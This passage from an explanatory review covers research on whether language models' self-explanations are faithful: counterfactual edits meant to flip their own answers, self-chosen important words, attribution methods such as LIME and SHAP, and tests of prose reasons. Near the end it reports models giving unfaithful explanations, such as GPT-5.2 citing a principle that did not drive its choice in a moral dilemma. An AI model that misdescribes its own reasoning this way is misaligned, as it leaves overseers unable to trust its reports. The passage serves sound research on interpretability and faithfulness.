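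Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed edits. In 30 written reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, they found no attempt to predict the model's own answer to the edited case. The model treated the classifier as some other system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. An unstable decision boundary explains little, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3's failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic is not the main obstacle either, because o3 always picked the closest of four cases correctly.

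### Has the finding held in 2026?

Larger models more often produce edits that change their own answers. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence implies another. On the reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen.

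The largest models changed a modest 8% to 25% of the text, though 8% of a 200-word review is still about 16 words. Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim that the edits are the smallest possible, so their results don't contradict the finding that minimal edits usually fail.

Medical questions gave worse results. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make a small, realistic change to each of 150 exam cases so that a specified wrong answer would become correct. Only 25% of the 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, the model changed a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a drug. Both errors occurred here too, with 57% of the failures leaving the answer as it was and 26% changing too much of the case. DeepSeek's model got 82% of the original questions right but succeeded in only 10% of its edits. Two of the six models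 also judged whether the changes were realistic. GPT-4o mini made 837 of the 900 judgements, so it must have judged some of its own edits, and no clinician checked the results.

Training can ease the trade-off between making an edit work and keeping it small. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models produce several edits of each text and scored them by whether they changed the answer, how strongly they shifted it, and how little of the text they altered. They then trained the models to prefer the best-scoring edit to the worst. Across four models and seven languages, the share of edits that changed the answer was about an eighth higher than with the untrained models, and the edits stayed slightly closer to the original texts. Many edits still failed, though. On topic classification, the share that succeeded rose from 62% to 68% for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

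The conflict persisted in the 2026 experiments, though larger models and training both helped. The experiments did not repeat the exhaustive search and used only small or mid-sized models, so they do not show how well the strongest current models would do.

### Explanations from outside the model

Token attribution gives a number to every token, which is a word or part of a word that a language model processes. A complete list for a 200-word review would have at least 200 entries, while a list the model writes itself is as short as the user wants.

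Tan and colleagues asked two models for a short list of the most important words in each of 100 reviews, blanked out those words, and had the same model fill in the blanks to reverse the review's sentiment. The last two columns show how often the model's classification then changed.

| Reviews | Average length | Words named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 11 words | 1 | 69% | 82% |
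| Amazon products | 11 words | 3 | 93% | 96% |
| Film-review sentences | 18 words | 1 | 62% | 70% |
| Film-review sentences | 18 words | 3 | 81% | 91% |
| Full film reviews | 213 words | 3 | 44% | 65% |
| Full film reviews | 213 words | 5 | 68% | 72% |

Rewriting the five words the model chose usually changed the answer, even though five words are only about 2% of a full review. Showing the model a counterfactual before it chose the words helped only slightly. When GPT-4o chose five words from each full review, the best result was 70%, a gain of two reviews in 100.

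Outside searches of the text classifiers described earlier found similarly short sets, with medians of one or two words. The comparison is loose because those classifiers record only which words occur, and the searches deleted words instead of rewriting them. An outside search has the advantage of testing each candidate before showing it to the user.

*iFlip* (2026) combines the two approaches by feeding the classifier's label back to a language model, which revises its edit over several rounds. One example shows why the model should stop revising once the classifier gives the intended label. The task was to make a sentence contradict a description of a man drawing in the dirt. In the second round, the model changed the sentence to one about a man cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, and the classifier labelled it a contradiction. In later rounds, the model added the man in the dirt back in,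 and the label reverted to neutral.

Attribution can also help check a model's explanation of its own answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It uses a version of LIME on tens of thousands of cases, whereas an earlier method with SHAP handled only about 100. If the two agree, the answer and the explanation draw on the same words, but the explanation may still misdescribe how those words affected the answer.

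### What carries over from tabular classifiers

Most of the earlier methods still apply if the input is a set of named facts, but they are harder to apply to free text. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) calculates SHAP values for language models that assess borrowers from structured financial data, and compares these values with the models' own explanations.

Text has no natural reference value. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence unlike anything the model normally receives, so Madsen and colleagues replaced words with a marker instead. The marker could have caused the same problem, but they were reassured that the results were similar whether they masked the listed words themselves or the model wrote the redactions.

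It is also unclear what counts as one change. Tan and colleagues give the example of "neither affordable, nor of good quality", which becomes positive when "neither" and "nor" change to "both" and "and". Changing those two words reverses two judgements, and an importance list might reasonably include "affordable" and "quality" instead. Testing whether the edit is irreducible doesn't help much, because undoing half of it leaves the ungrammatical "both affordable, nor of good quality". In the loan model, by contrast, someone could at least fill in a form with any combination of old and new values.

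Attribution is even harder when the model writes a long reply instead of choosing a label. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) notes that LIME and SHAP do not extend easily to such output, because it has no single score to divide among the input words.

A self-explanation that passes its check may not come from any knowledge the model has of itself. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass just by imitating people consistently, both when it classifies a text and when it edits one. Results from Kalyvas and colleagues support this caution. When they had models list the decisive words first and then change only those, the edits usually matched the evidence marked by human readers more closely than edits from a plain request did. But the share of edits that worked rose in 11 of 20 settings and fell in nine, including all six settings for the three largest Qwen models.

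*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a language model for an explanation can influence its decision, and that a single run is weak evidence when the same input can produce different answers.

Reasons in ordinary prose are harder to check because they contain no specific edit to test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) examines whether such reasons help other models predict what the first model will do in related cases. They improved predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still highly misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, an explanation the paper classes as unfaithful. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the same question.
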